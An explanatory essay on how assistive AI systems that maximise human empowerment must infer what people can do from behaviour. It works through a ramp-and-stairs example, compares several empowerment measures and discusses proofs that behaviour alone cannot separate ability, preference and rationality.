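# Telling inability from unwillingness when an AI infers human capability from behavior

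## An option nobody takes may be impossible or unwanted

Assistive AI helps a person act, as with a robot arm on a wheelchair, a wearable robot that supports a weak elbow, or a program that completes a programmer's code. In most of this work, the AI estimates what the person is trying to do and helps them do it. In a smaller line of research, the AI instead tries to widen the range of things the person could do and leaves the choice to them. Researchers call their measure of this range empowerment. An AI with this aim doesn't, in principle, need to know what people want, but it does need to know what they can do. Its most plentiful evidence is everyday behavior, which is a poor guide to ability because someone who never takes an option may be unable to take it or may just not want it.

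### Ana and Ben

A building has two rooms, with a ramp leading to room A and stairs leading to room B. Ana and Ben always go to room A. Ana can climb the stairs but does not want to, while Ben cannot climb them. An AI that runs the building and logs where people go will have identical records for both, and another year of logging the same behavior will not show which of them is unable to climb the stairs.

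A camera might help determine whether Ben can climb stairs if he uses a wheelchair. But many people who can't climb stairs look like anyone else on a ramp, and seeing someone walk slowly doesn't show whether they could climb a flight.

Now suppose the AI can order a lift to room B. The lift would let Ben into a room he could not enter before, but Ana can already get there without it. If the AI assumes that both dislike room B, Ben doesn't get a lift. If it assumes that neither can climb, it may pay for a lift that Ana does not need, or send a robot upstairs to fetch things she could fetch herself.

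The same confusion arises with working robots. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability*, describe a wearable robot that supports the elbow and wrist along an expected path. When the arm leaves the path, the user may be reaching for something else or may lack the strength to stay on it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. If the cup tilts, the person may have meant to tilt it or may have been unable to keep it level.

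### What a wrong guess costs

When an AI overestimates what a person can do, it gives too little help. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When Not to Help* that in physical caregiving this can lead to a failed task or an injury. Li and colleagues describe a less obvious harm. If their robot mistook a loss of strength for a change of plan, it would adjust its path to follow the failing arm and withhold the support the user needed.

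A similar mistake can occur in the coffee example. A user might spill three quarters of the cup despite trying their best. A robot that assumes every user has perfect control will compare this attempt with the tidier ones it thinks the user could have made. Its mistake about the user's ability will then lead it to conclude, wrongly, that the user likes spilling coffee.

When an AI underestimates a person's ability, it helps too much. Liu and colleagues regard this as a dominant failure in robot caregiving. In their example, a robot helping someone make a sandwich fetches an ingredient near the edge of the person's reach, though the person could safely have got it. The help is intrusive and takes away something the person could do. Over time, such help can contribute to learned non-use, in which people stop using a limb or skill in daily life although the ability remains or has returned. *Human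 Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, a 2022 paper on robots that help through social interaction, similarly argues that a robot that constantly outlines every correct step leaves the user few choices. Too little help can also reduce independence, and waiting for a request doesn't solve the problem, since people may be too shy to ask or unsure whether they may.

Either error mostly harms the person. Ben loses the use of a room, and Ana loses practice on the stairs and some say over her own day. Money also matters, because if the budget covers only one lift, putting it in the wrong place leaves someone like Ben without one. Both errors are hard to correct because later behavior does not reveal them. Without a lift, Ben keeps going to room A, as he would if he disliked room B. Ana never takes the stairs because a robot fetches everything for her, but an AI that thought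 she couldn't climb them would predict the same behavior.

Whether a robot should err toward underestimating its user's abilities depends on how it will use the estimate. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring that way when interpreting what a clumsy demonstration was meant to show, because it is charitable to assume that the person did their best. Liu and colleagues, who want to decide whether a robot should step in, are chiefly worried about underestimation. If the robot assumes that a person who was simply not trying did their best, it will give unneeded help.

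### Why not work out what people want

If the AI knew that Ben badly wanted to see room B, his staying away would strongly suggest that something stopped him. An obvious remedy is therefore to learn people's goals. In this literature, a goal is a condition that a person might want the world to meet, such as being in room B. A reward is a number that scores how good an outcome is for the person, so it can represent how much they want something. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would explain a person's observed behavior.

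Some researchers would rather not depend on inferring people's goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that people may pursue their goals poorly, not know them, or change their minds, and that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong reward can do real damage. The paper compares a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite arguments that human goals change, cannot be determined from data, and can be predicted only with uncertainty. Their robot neither knows nor forms beliefs about the actual goals of the people around it.

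*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for this kind of help, using the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal might guess B, open the wrong door and leave the person stuck. A robot that aims at empowerment opens both B and C. The paper also argues that a robot that knows the goal must still choose how to help. When heavy objects block a hallway, the robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. Both get the person there, but only clearing a path keeps the person the main actor.

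The idea has since spread beyond robots. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to assistants that complete a programmer's code. The assistant writes the predictable parts so that the programmer can focus on design decisions, and it doesn't try to infer what the program is for.

The four-door example depends on information about the person's ability, however. The robot leaves door D shut because it leads to the same place as C, and leaves door A shut because A is "too small for the person". The robot in the example already has this information about what the person can do, but a robot in a real building would have to obtain it.

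### What the AI must know about a person

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. As far as we can tell from the log, Ana and Ben have the same policy, which is to take the ramp with probability one.

A goal-conditioned policy is a model of what a person would do in each situation if they had a given goal. Given the goal of being in room B, Ana would take the stairs and arrive, but Ben would not arrive, whatever he tried. They differ only in how they would act on this goal, and neither log contains any sign of it.

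A person's feasible set is the set of options they could carry out if they tried. Economists call it the choice set, and Jonnavittula and Losey use that term for all the demonstrations a given user can show a robot. Ana's feasible set contains both rooms, while Ben's contains only room A.

A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine its value. A coin's bias is identifiable from tosses. Ten tosses give a rough estimate, and a million give a very good one. Ben's feasible set is not identifiable from his log, because the log fits equally well with a man who can reach only room A and a man who can reach both rooms but likes A better. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

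Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it for artificial agents and animals in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, with the motto "keep your options open". They borrowed the mathematics from communication engineering, treating actions as the signal an agent sends and later states of the world as the signal received. When every action has a predictable result, empowerment depends only on the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. Two outcomes give one bit, four give two bits, and a single unavoidable outcome gives zero. If outcomes differ only by which room a person ends up in, Ana has one bit and Ben has zero.

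Klyubin and colleagues stress that the measure concerns what an agent could do in principle, which generally differs from what it does. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key is more empowered even if it never chooses to leave.

Empowerment counts options the agent never uses, so a mistake about what the agent can do directly changes the result. Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of an agent that can take up to five steps on an endless grid. Without obstacles, it can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. They then added a box. If the agent cannot push the box, its empowerment falls as it gets closer, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some routes. If it can push the box, its empowerment rises as it gets closer, to as much as 7.79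 bits, because it can also change where the box is. An observer who doesn't know whether the agent can push the box therefore can't tell whether the box raises or lowers its empowerment.

Measures that refer to goals need the same information. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is based on how likely a person would be to attain each of many possible goals if they pursued it. That likelihood comes from a goal-conditioned policy, which is the robot's model of the human. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in building such a system could lead to "wishful thinking" about human behavior. A robot that wrongly assumed Ben would climb if he wanted to would overestimate his power and see little reason to order a lift.

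### Cannot, does not want to, or not at that price

Ana and Ben are clear cases, and many people fall between them. Someone might be able to get up the stairs, but only in ten minutes, with pain and some risk of falling. It would be odd to say this person does not want to go to room B, but it is not quite true that they cannot.

Let *v* stand for how much more a person values being in room B than in room A, and let *c* stand for the burden of the climb in effort, pain, time and risk, on the same scale. Suppose the person climbs when *v* is greater than *c*. Ana stays down because her *v* is about zero, although her *c* is small. The person with the painful climb may have a large *v* and a still larger *c*. No value of *v* would be enough to get Ben up the climb. From the log, we can infer the same thing about all three, that *v* does not exceed *c*.

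If a fire broke out in room A and the stairs were the only escape, Ana would go up at once, and the person who finds the climb painful might well follow. Ben would need someone to carry him. So "cannot" often means "cannot without more pain or effort than this is worth", and inability becomes a matter of degree. A feasible set has no sharp boundary until someone decides how much hardship a person can face and still count as able. That decision depends on what the help is for. A lift is for everyday use, so when ordering one, it seems right to count a person who would climb the stairs only to escape a fire among those who cannot climb them.

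Census practice already treats ability this way. The Washington Group, which writes disability questions for national censuses and surveys, has a question that fits Ana and Ben: "Do you have difficulty walking or climbing steps?" The four possible answers are no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and "cannot do it at all". In its rationale for the *WG Short Set on Functioning (WG-SS)*, the group describes disability as an interaction between a person's capabilities and the barriers around them, and rejects the view that it is a fixed state a person either has or lacks. On that view, Ben's difficulty comes from both the stairs and his legs.

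A person's ability can also be unreliable or change over time. Someone may be able to climb the stairs on four days out of five. Heitzig and Potham's measure can represent this because it grades the capability to attain a goal from zero to one. Liu and colleagues note that a person's reach shrinks with fatigue over an afternoon and with some diseases over years, so even a correct estimate goes out of date.

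WHO (2007), in a guide to its International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, distinguishes performance, which is what a person does in their current environment, from capacity, which is the highest level of functioning they are likely to reach in a standard environment without aids or assistance. An assistive AI needs this distinction, because Ana and Ben perform alike but differ in capacity. However, the guide then obscures the difference between them by attributing any shortfall of performance below capacity to some barrier in the environment. Ana's capacity for stairs exceeds her performance because she does not care to climb, and no barrier stops her. The guide lists habits and character among the personal factors that shape disability, but its rule for interpreting the gap does not allow for them.

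### The question and the evidence

What evidence would let an AI tell Ana from Ben, and what must the AI assume before it can use that evidence? Mathematical proofs can establish which facts about a person an AI can't learn by watching, however long it watches. Economists face a similar problem with records of purchases and applications, because someone who never bought a product may have found it too expensive, out of stock or unappealing. They have developed ways to estimate which options people really had. Psychologists have studied how people judge whether someone else can't act or won't, a judgment people make all the time, with some success and some characteristic mistakes.

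Inability can also lead to unwillingness, which makes the two harder to separate than the example suggests. Laboratory and clinical studies describe animals and patients who stopped trying after repeated failure and did not start again when success became possible. Philosophers have argued that people can also stop wanting options they believe they don't have. If Ben stopped wanting to see room B long ago, asking him what he wants will not reveal what he has lost.

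Other evidence comes from asking questions and running experiments. Survey researchers ask people directly what they could do. Field experiments raise the reward for an action, or remove an obstacle to it, and record who responds. For example, Ana might climb the stairs to room B if there were a prize there, and Ben might come if there were a lift. Some assistive robots ask a person to reach for a target, then update an estimate of the person's range. Each of these methods takes people's time and patience or risks a fall, and several work only if the AI already knows something about what the person wants. Whether empowerment spares an AI the work of inferring goals depends on how much it must already know.

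## What measures of human empowerment assume about ability

Every formula for a person's empowerment requires the AI to supply some facts about the person. The AI may have to list the actions open to them, predict what happens when they try one, or model how they choose. A programmer could therefore represent Ben's difficulty with stairs by leaving "climb the stairs" off the list of actions, by listing it with no chance of success, or by modeling Ben as never choosing it.

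To compare the formulas, we also assume that Ana and Ben each start in the hall and that the only outcome that counts is the room a person ends up in. If Ben tries the stairs, he gives up after a step or two and takes the ramp, so he ends up in room A either way.

### Channel capacity

The oldest of these measures rests on mutual information, which is the amount that one thing reveals about another. Here it is the amount that the state a person ends up in reveals about the action they took:

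*I*(*a*; *s′*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s′* | *a*) log₂ [ *p*(*s′* | *a*) / *p*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over every pair of an action *a* and a later state *s′*. The person takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and *s′* then follows with probability *p*(*s′* | *a*). The term *p*(*s′*) is the overall probability of ending up in *s′*. If every action leads to the same state, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the information is also 0.

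Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), define an agent's empowerment as the largest value this quantity can take:

*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*a*; *s′*)

This is the channel capacity, the most information the agent's actions could carry about later states, over all ways of choosing those actions. Over several steps, *a* is a whole sequence of actions and *s′* is what the agent senses at the end. The agent is described as having "free will" and can perform any sequence it likes. Because the formula uses the distribution *p*(*a*) that maximizes this information, the result depends only on *p*(*s′* | *a*), the probability of each outcome given each action sequence, and not on how the agent actually behaves.

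With the right table, the formula gives Ben 0 bits and Ana 1 bit, which she would reach by splitting her trips evenly between the ramp and the stairs. But neither of them has ever tried the stairs, so an AI with only the log has no data for the stairs row of the table. If it fills that row with the usual assumption that stairs take people upstairs, Ben also gets 1 bit, so he doesn't get a lift.

The measure didn't have this problem in its first use, because an agent was measuring itself. Klyubin and colleagues define it through the agent's own sensors and actuators and set aside how much control the agent appears to have from a "god's eye view". *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, likewise holds that the agent's embodiment determines its empowerment. A robot can learn what its actions do by moving its own arm and recording what happens, whereas an assistive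 AI has to work out what actions do when somebody else's body performs them.

Partial ability poses no difficulty in principle. If someone gets up the stairs on four attempts out of five and otherwise ends up in room A, their capacity is 0.62 bits. To calculate this, the AI still needs an estimate of how often the person's attempts succeed.

The result also depends on which differences between outcomes count. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand has the same outcome as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different outcome if the reader can feel which hand moved. An AI that counts too many differences can raise measured empowerment without helping the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing capacity can prefer an interface that gives broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person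 might have. For example, if someone installed eight lamps in room A and Ben could light any one of them, he would have 3 bits of empowerment but still couldn't get upstairs.

### The spread of end states

Capacity is slow to compute when positions and speeds vary continuously. For their study with real people, Du and colleagues therefore used a rougher quantity. A simulator starts from the current state *s*, plays out *M* sequences of random actions and records where each one ends:

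*V*(*s*) = Var(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₘ)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the final states of the *M* runs, and Var is their variance, the average squared distance from their mean. The assistant's reward is *R* = *R*₀ + *wV*, where *R*₀ covers everything else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions, and *w* sets how much the spread counts.

The AI simulates random actions in place of the person's own, so it needs no information about their goals or habits. Only the simulator represents their abilities. If room A is at position 0, room B is at position 1, and the random actions lead up the ramp half the time, a simulator in which everyone can climb gives both Ana and Ben a variance of 0.25, while one that includes Ben's difficulty gives him 0.

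Variance behaves oddly in ways that capacity does not. Moving room B twice as far away would quadruple Ana's score, though she would have no more rooms to choose from. Random movement also counts as control, so an icy floor that sends people sliding in all directions can produce a high score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes that noise is small and about the same everywhere.

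In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid was hemmed in by blocks that were too heavy for the person to move but that a robot could move. The robot assumed that the person could step into any adjacent free space, which was true because the experimenters had built the simulated person that way. When four blocks surrounded the person, a robot that counted reachable end states got the person to the goal in all 100 trials. A robot that tried to infer the goal, treating every cell as a candidate, succeeded in half. When given two candidates, one of them correct, the goal-inferring robot also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.57 steps against 4.8 for the robot that counted end states.

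The failures of goal inference resemble Ben's situation. The robot sometimes pushed a block onto the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence of their goal.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots that could override their commands. One copilot's reward included the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random runs. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% with the other. They also rated it as making the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt was not statistically significant. Some commented that it steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

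These are good results for people who all have the same working controls. The game's code determines what each command does, so the experimenters did not have to find out what any player could do. Players differed in skill, but the bonus has no term for skill, so a lander at a given height and speed earns the same bonus whoever is playing.

Tests with simulated pilots suggest that this matters. For a pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It did not help a pilot that kept repeating its last command, which landed 38.4% of the time without the bonus and 37.3% with it. A reviewer of the paper objected that both experiments offered very few actions (NeurIPS, 2020). A person's body can take far more actions, and no one has a full specification of them.

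### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* removes the need for a simulator by dropping the maximization. It measures the same information under the way the person actually behaves:

*E*(eff) = expected value of Σ γᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)

At time *t*, the person is in state *s*ₜ and takes action *a*ₜ. The later state *s*⁺ lies a random number of steps ahead, usually a few and occasionally many. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead *s*⁺ tends to be and makes later moments count for less in the sum. The paper calls the result effective empowerment. Its stated reason for the change is that an AI can collect samples of what a person does now, but not of what they would do under some other, more powerful policy.

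A neural network learns to estimate the mutual information from records of states, actions and what came later. It estimates the ratio of how likely a later state is after a particular action to how likely it is when the action is unknown. The average logarithm of that ratio is the mutual information. The assistant then learns by trial and error to act in ways that increase it. The paper presents this as a way to empower people "without assuming a human model".

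With a single choice between ramp and stairs, the sum reduces to one term. Ana and Ben both take the ramp every time. Learning which action they took adds nothing to a prediction of where they will be, so both get 0 bits. That is right for Ben and wrong for Ana. If Ana took the stairs one time in ten, her score would be

0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

If Ben tried the stairs one time in ten, he would still score 0, because he would end up in room A regardless. So effective empowerment responds to ability, but only in the actions people actually take. Ana's ability to climb stairs would not change, but her score would rise to 1 bit if she split her visits evenly, then fall back to 0 if she came to prefer room B and always took the stairs.

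A lift might not change Ben's score either. Suppose he has wanted to see room B all along and, once he has a lift, goes there on every visit. His behavior is as predictable as before, so his score is still 0 bits. An assistant that installed the lift as an experiment to raise his score would find a gain only if Ben went to room B on some visits and the other room on others.

The paper's mathematical analysis, which includes a theorem linking the measure to reward, avoids this case by assuming that goals vary, either within one person or across a population. But pooling people creates another error. If one visitor in ten takes the stairs, the pooled log gives 0.47 bits, and an AI that applied this figure to everyone would credit Ben with it.

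In the paper's experiments, the assistant did better than Du and colleagues' method on grids with five to ten blocks and in Overcooked, a cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 points with the new assistant and 69 with one that acted at random. All the people in these tests were simulated, with policies their programmers had supplied. The results show that the estimate is good enough to train a useful assistant, but the experiments did not test whether it is right about someone who leaves an option unused.

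Readers also need to check which measure a paper means by "empowerment". *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* first defines it as the maximum and then uses the word for effective empowerment. In the paper's example of the two locked rooms, the key adds nothing to its holder's effective empowerment until they use it.

### Predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the work on coding assistants, simplifies effective empowerment further. Its method, Empower, considers only the next token a programmer writes, a token being a word or piece of a word. The information this token carries about the later program can't exceed its entropy, which is its unpredictability in bits:

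*I*(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ *H*(next token | text so far)

Writing predictable text therefore involves little empowerment, which is why *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* leaves it to the assistant. The method goes through existing programs, picks a point in each, and trains the assistant to continue from there for *i*\* tokens:

*i*\* = the largest *i* for which −log₂ *π̂*(next *i* tokens | text so far) < *η*

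Here *π̂* is a language model's probability for the text that actually came next, and *η* is a threshold. In the simulated tests, *η* was 0.32, so the assistant learned only continuations with a probability above about 80%. In the study with people, *η* was 4, which allowed any continuation with a probability above 6.25%.

The method represents the person with a model, *π̂*. Ideally this would be the programmer's own policy, but nobody has that, so the method uses an ordinary language model instead. In the experiments, *π̂* was the assistant itself before training, and it was given only the code so far, not the problem the code was meant to solve. A language model also wrote the 4,138 solutions used for training. The method therefore contains information about how code usually continues, but none about what a particular programmer can write.

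Two programmers might both write a long loop where a built-in function would do. One knows the function but prefers the loop, and the other has never heard of it. The assistant would complete the loop for both. A robot that followed the same rule in the building would take both Ana and Ben up the ramp. Entropy can also overstate how much a person's choices affect the outcome. If Ben tried the stairs one time in ten and failed each time, his actions would have an entropy of 0.47 bits, although they made no difference to where he ended up.

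In the study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was an untrained version of the same model that wrote at most 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the Empower assistant (*p* = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long.

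In tests where another language model simulated the programmer, the method raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline.

This is fair evidence that a coding assistant should stop where the text stops being predictable. But a wrong guess about a programmer's ability does little harm, because the programmer can ignore an unwanted suggestion and keep typing. Ben can't make up for a missing lift that way.

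### Goal attainment

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, first set out their measure of goal attainment. In the revised version of 2026, a person's capability *C* to attain a goal *g* from state *s* has three cases:

*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if the goal already holds in state *s*

*C*(*s*, *g*) = 0 if it does not hold and nothing more can happen

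*C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × the expected value of *C*(*s′*, *g*) otherwise

The expected value is an average over the possible next states *s′*, given that the person acts as someone with goal *g* would. The discount γ, just below 1, makes goals that take longer count for slightly less. A person's power *W* then combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

*W*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors goals the person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, the person who gets up the stairs four times out of five has 0.71 bits.

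If the only two goals are being in room A and being in room B, then with γ at 0.99, Ana has 0.97 bits and Ben has −0.03. As γ approaches 1, these values approach 1 and 0. But Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy some goal, so being in the hall should count as a goal too. Ana then has 1.58 bits and Ben has 1, which is a smaller gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement and allow γ to equal 1, so with only the two room goals, the values are exactly 1 and 0.

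This answer is correct, and it comes entirely from the goal-conditioned policy and the predicted results of each action. Heitzig and Potham describe the policy as "given". To calculate *C* for room B, the AI needs to know what Ana and Ben would each do if they wanted to be there and what would happen when they tried, and the log doesn't contain either.

They do suggest a form that the policy could take:

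*π*(*a* | *s*, *g*) = *ν* *π*₀(*a* | *s*, *g*) + (1 − *ν*) exp[*β* *Q*(*s*, *g*, *a*)] / Σ exp[*β* *Q*(*s*, *g*, *b*)]

With probability *ν*, the person acts out of habit, which *π*₀ describes. Otherwise they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better actions more often. *Q* is how well an action serves the goal, *β* is the rationality parameter, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and at large *β* they almost always choose the best action.

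Each of these numbers can change who seems able to do what. Suppose the AI treats Ana's visits to room A as a habit and assumes that, nine times out of ten, she would take the ramp regardless of what she wanted. Her capability for room B falls to 0.1 and her power to 0.01 bits, almost the same as Ben's. Without the habit in the model, her power is 1 bit. Both models fit her log if she doesn't want to see room B.

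The rationality parameter has a similar effect. If habit is left out and *Q* is 1 for an action that attains the goal and 0 for one that doesn't, Ana picks the right route 88% of the time with *β* = 2 and has 0.63 bits. With *β* = 0, she attains each goal half the time and has −1 bit, which puts her below Ben, who always reaches room A. The measure ranks Ana as less powerful than Ben whenever *β* is below about 0.9, even though she can climb and he can't.

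The AI would act on such estimates. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot choosing how many options to give someone would offer roughly (*e*^*β* − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is about six options for a person with *β* = 2 and two for a person with *β* = 1. They consider this an advantage over channel capacity, under which a robot would offer as many options as possible and might overwhelm people. The advantage depends on estimating *β* correctly. If the robot mistakes Ana's lack of interest for poor judgment, it will offer her fewer options.

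An AI could take its policy from data about people in general. Heitzig and Potham expect to draw the list of possible goals from the statistical knowledge in large language models, so the AI would not have to collect data on each individual's goals. Using general data for ability would defeat the purpose, because it would hide the differences between individuals. If nine in ten visitors can climb stairs, a model of the average visitor gives Ana and Ben the same 0.86 bits.

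The 2025 paper tested the measure in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without information about which cell the person wanted to reach. But the simulation specified that the person could not open the door alone and could walk anywhere once it was open, so the robot didn't have to discover either fact. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the general condition for their own theorems, which hold for the modeled human and apply to the actual one "as far as the model is accurate".

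An error about one person also affects how an AI divides help between several. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power into a total in which gains to the least powerful count most:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*W*)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the total favors those with little power. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, which gives Ana and Ben a total of −0.58. A lift that brings Ben up to 1 bit raises the total to 0, a gain of 0.58. An AI that wrongly believes both can climb estimates the total at 0 without the lift, so it sees no gain in building one. An AI that believes neither can climb estimates the total at −1 and values the lift at a full bit, so it might build this lift before another that would help more.

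The table gives the scores for an AI that has only the log and assumes, where a measure requires it, that anyone can climb stairs. In the last row, the AI is instead given the correct policies. The true values are 1 bit for Ana and 0 bits for Ben.

| Measure | What the AI must have | Ana | Ben | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | The result of every action, including those the person never takes | 1 bit | 1 bit | Overestimates Ben |
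| Spread of end states | A simulator that includes the person's body | 0.25 (variance) | 0.25 (variance) | Overestimates Ben |
| Effective empowerment | Records of actions and what followed | 0 bits | 0 bits | Underestimates Ana |
| Predictability, as in Empower | A model of what people usually do next | 0 bits | 0 bits | Underestimates Ana |
| Goal attainment | What the person would do for each goal, and with what result | 1 bit | 0 bits | Repeats any error in the policy |

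## Proofs that behavior alone does not separate ability, wants and rationality

Goal attainment scores Ana and Ben correctly only if the AI already has the right goal-conditioned policy for each of them. The natural way to get these policies is to infer people's wants, abilities and ways of making decisions from their behavior. Researchers have proved that this kind of inference has limits. The best-known result covers wants and decision-making, and a small extension adds ability.

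### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as having two components. A reward function gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner is whatever turns those scores into behavior, including the person's reasoning, habits, biases and mistakes. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and *π* the policy, then

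*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer tries to infer a person's reward from their policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Any pair of planner and reward that produces the policy is a possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann make the inference as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the complete policy, so further observation would add nothing.

Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Since this works for every reward function, behavior alone cannot rule out any of them.

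Ana's policy is to take the ramp. A fully rational planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, produces this policy if the ramp is worth 1 and the stairs 0. A fully anti-rational planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, produces it if the ramp is worth −1 and the stairs 0, which would mean that Ana takes the ramp because she hates it. An indifferent planner takes the ramp whatever the rewards are, even if every action is worth 0 and Ana wants nothing.

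Each of these degenerate pairs predicts every trip Ana makes, though none is a plausible description of her. An AI that accepted the rational pair would keep her on the ramp, while one that accepted the anti-rational pair would try to get her off it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how large the AI's regret could be, where regret is the reward someone loses because the AI did not do what was best for them. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that behavior cannot exclude.

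### Simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

The paper's main claim is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, does not rule out an Ana who always does what she hates, even though such an Ana seems contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because each needs only a line or two of code beyond the policy. For the indifferent pair, that code amounts to "return this policy whatever the reward".

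Simplicity also doesn't separate a sensible reward from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged, because the two signs cancel. They add hardly any code, so "Ana likes room A and chooses well" is about as simple as "Ana dislikes room A and chooses badly".

The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give three arguments for it. First, a sensible pair has to specify how far each decision departs from what would be rational, which takes a lot of detail. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes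 with their own earlier opinions, so the policy alone does not seem to determine what is rational. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that extracts wants from behavior but have not found one.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Human behavior is complex, so a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior. If people's brains pursue wants with a particular set of biases, the shortest program for their behavior might contain both the wants and the biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since a programmer would have to build them from that program.

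The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. "At first there was nothing, and then exactly these events happened" fits every observation ever made, and we could construct it from the record of events as easily as the indifferent planner. Few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. However, someone who only wants to predict events can often ignore the line between laws and starting conditions, while an AI trying to help Ana has to distinguish her wants from her mistakes, because it should serve the wants and make up for the mistakes.

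The conjecture could therefore be false, but the problem of opposite rewards does not depend on it. Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent pair still rates as simple, because it runs as fast as the policy. The choice of programming language matters more. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible.

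### Ability as a third unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann take the list of available actions as given, so their theorem does not cover whether Ben can climb. The extension that follows is not in their paper. Let *F* be the person's feasible set, and let the planner take account of it:

*p*(*R*, *F*) = *π*

The one-line proof also works here. For every reward function and every feasible set that includes the ramp, there is a planner that always takes the ramp.

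When a person's abilities are also unknown, the ambiguity remains even if the AI knows the planner exactly. Suppose the AI knows that a person is fully rational. If the ramp is worth 1 and the stairs 0, and the person can use both, they take the ramp. If the ramp is worth 0 and the stairs 1, but the person can only use the ramp, they also take the ramp. A strong preference against the stairs and an inability to use them therefore produce the same policy. Assuming that people are rational is the usual way around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it does not resolve this ambiguity.

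The table shows four people whose logs are identical.

| Person | Planner | Reward for ramp, stairs | Feasible set | What a lift would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can climb, prefers room A | Rational | 1, 0 | Ramp and stairs | No new room |
| Cannot climb, would prefer room B | Rational | 0, 1 | Ramp | The room they want |
| Cannot climb, prefers room A | Rational | 1, 0 | Ramp | A room they would not use for now |
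| Can climb, would prefer room B, takes the ramp out of habit | Habitual | 0, 1 | Ramp and stairs | No new room |

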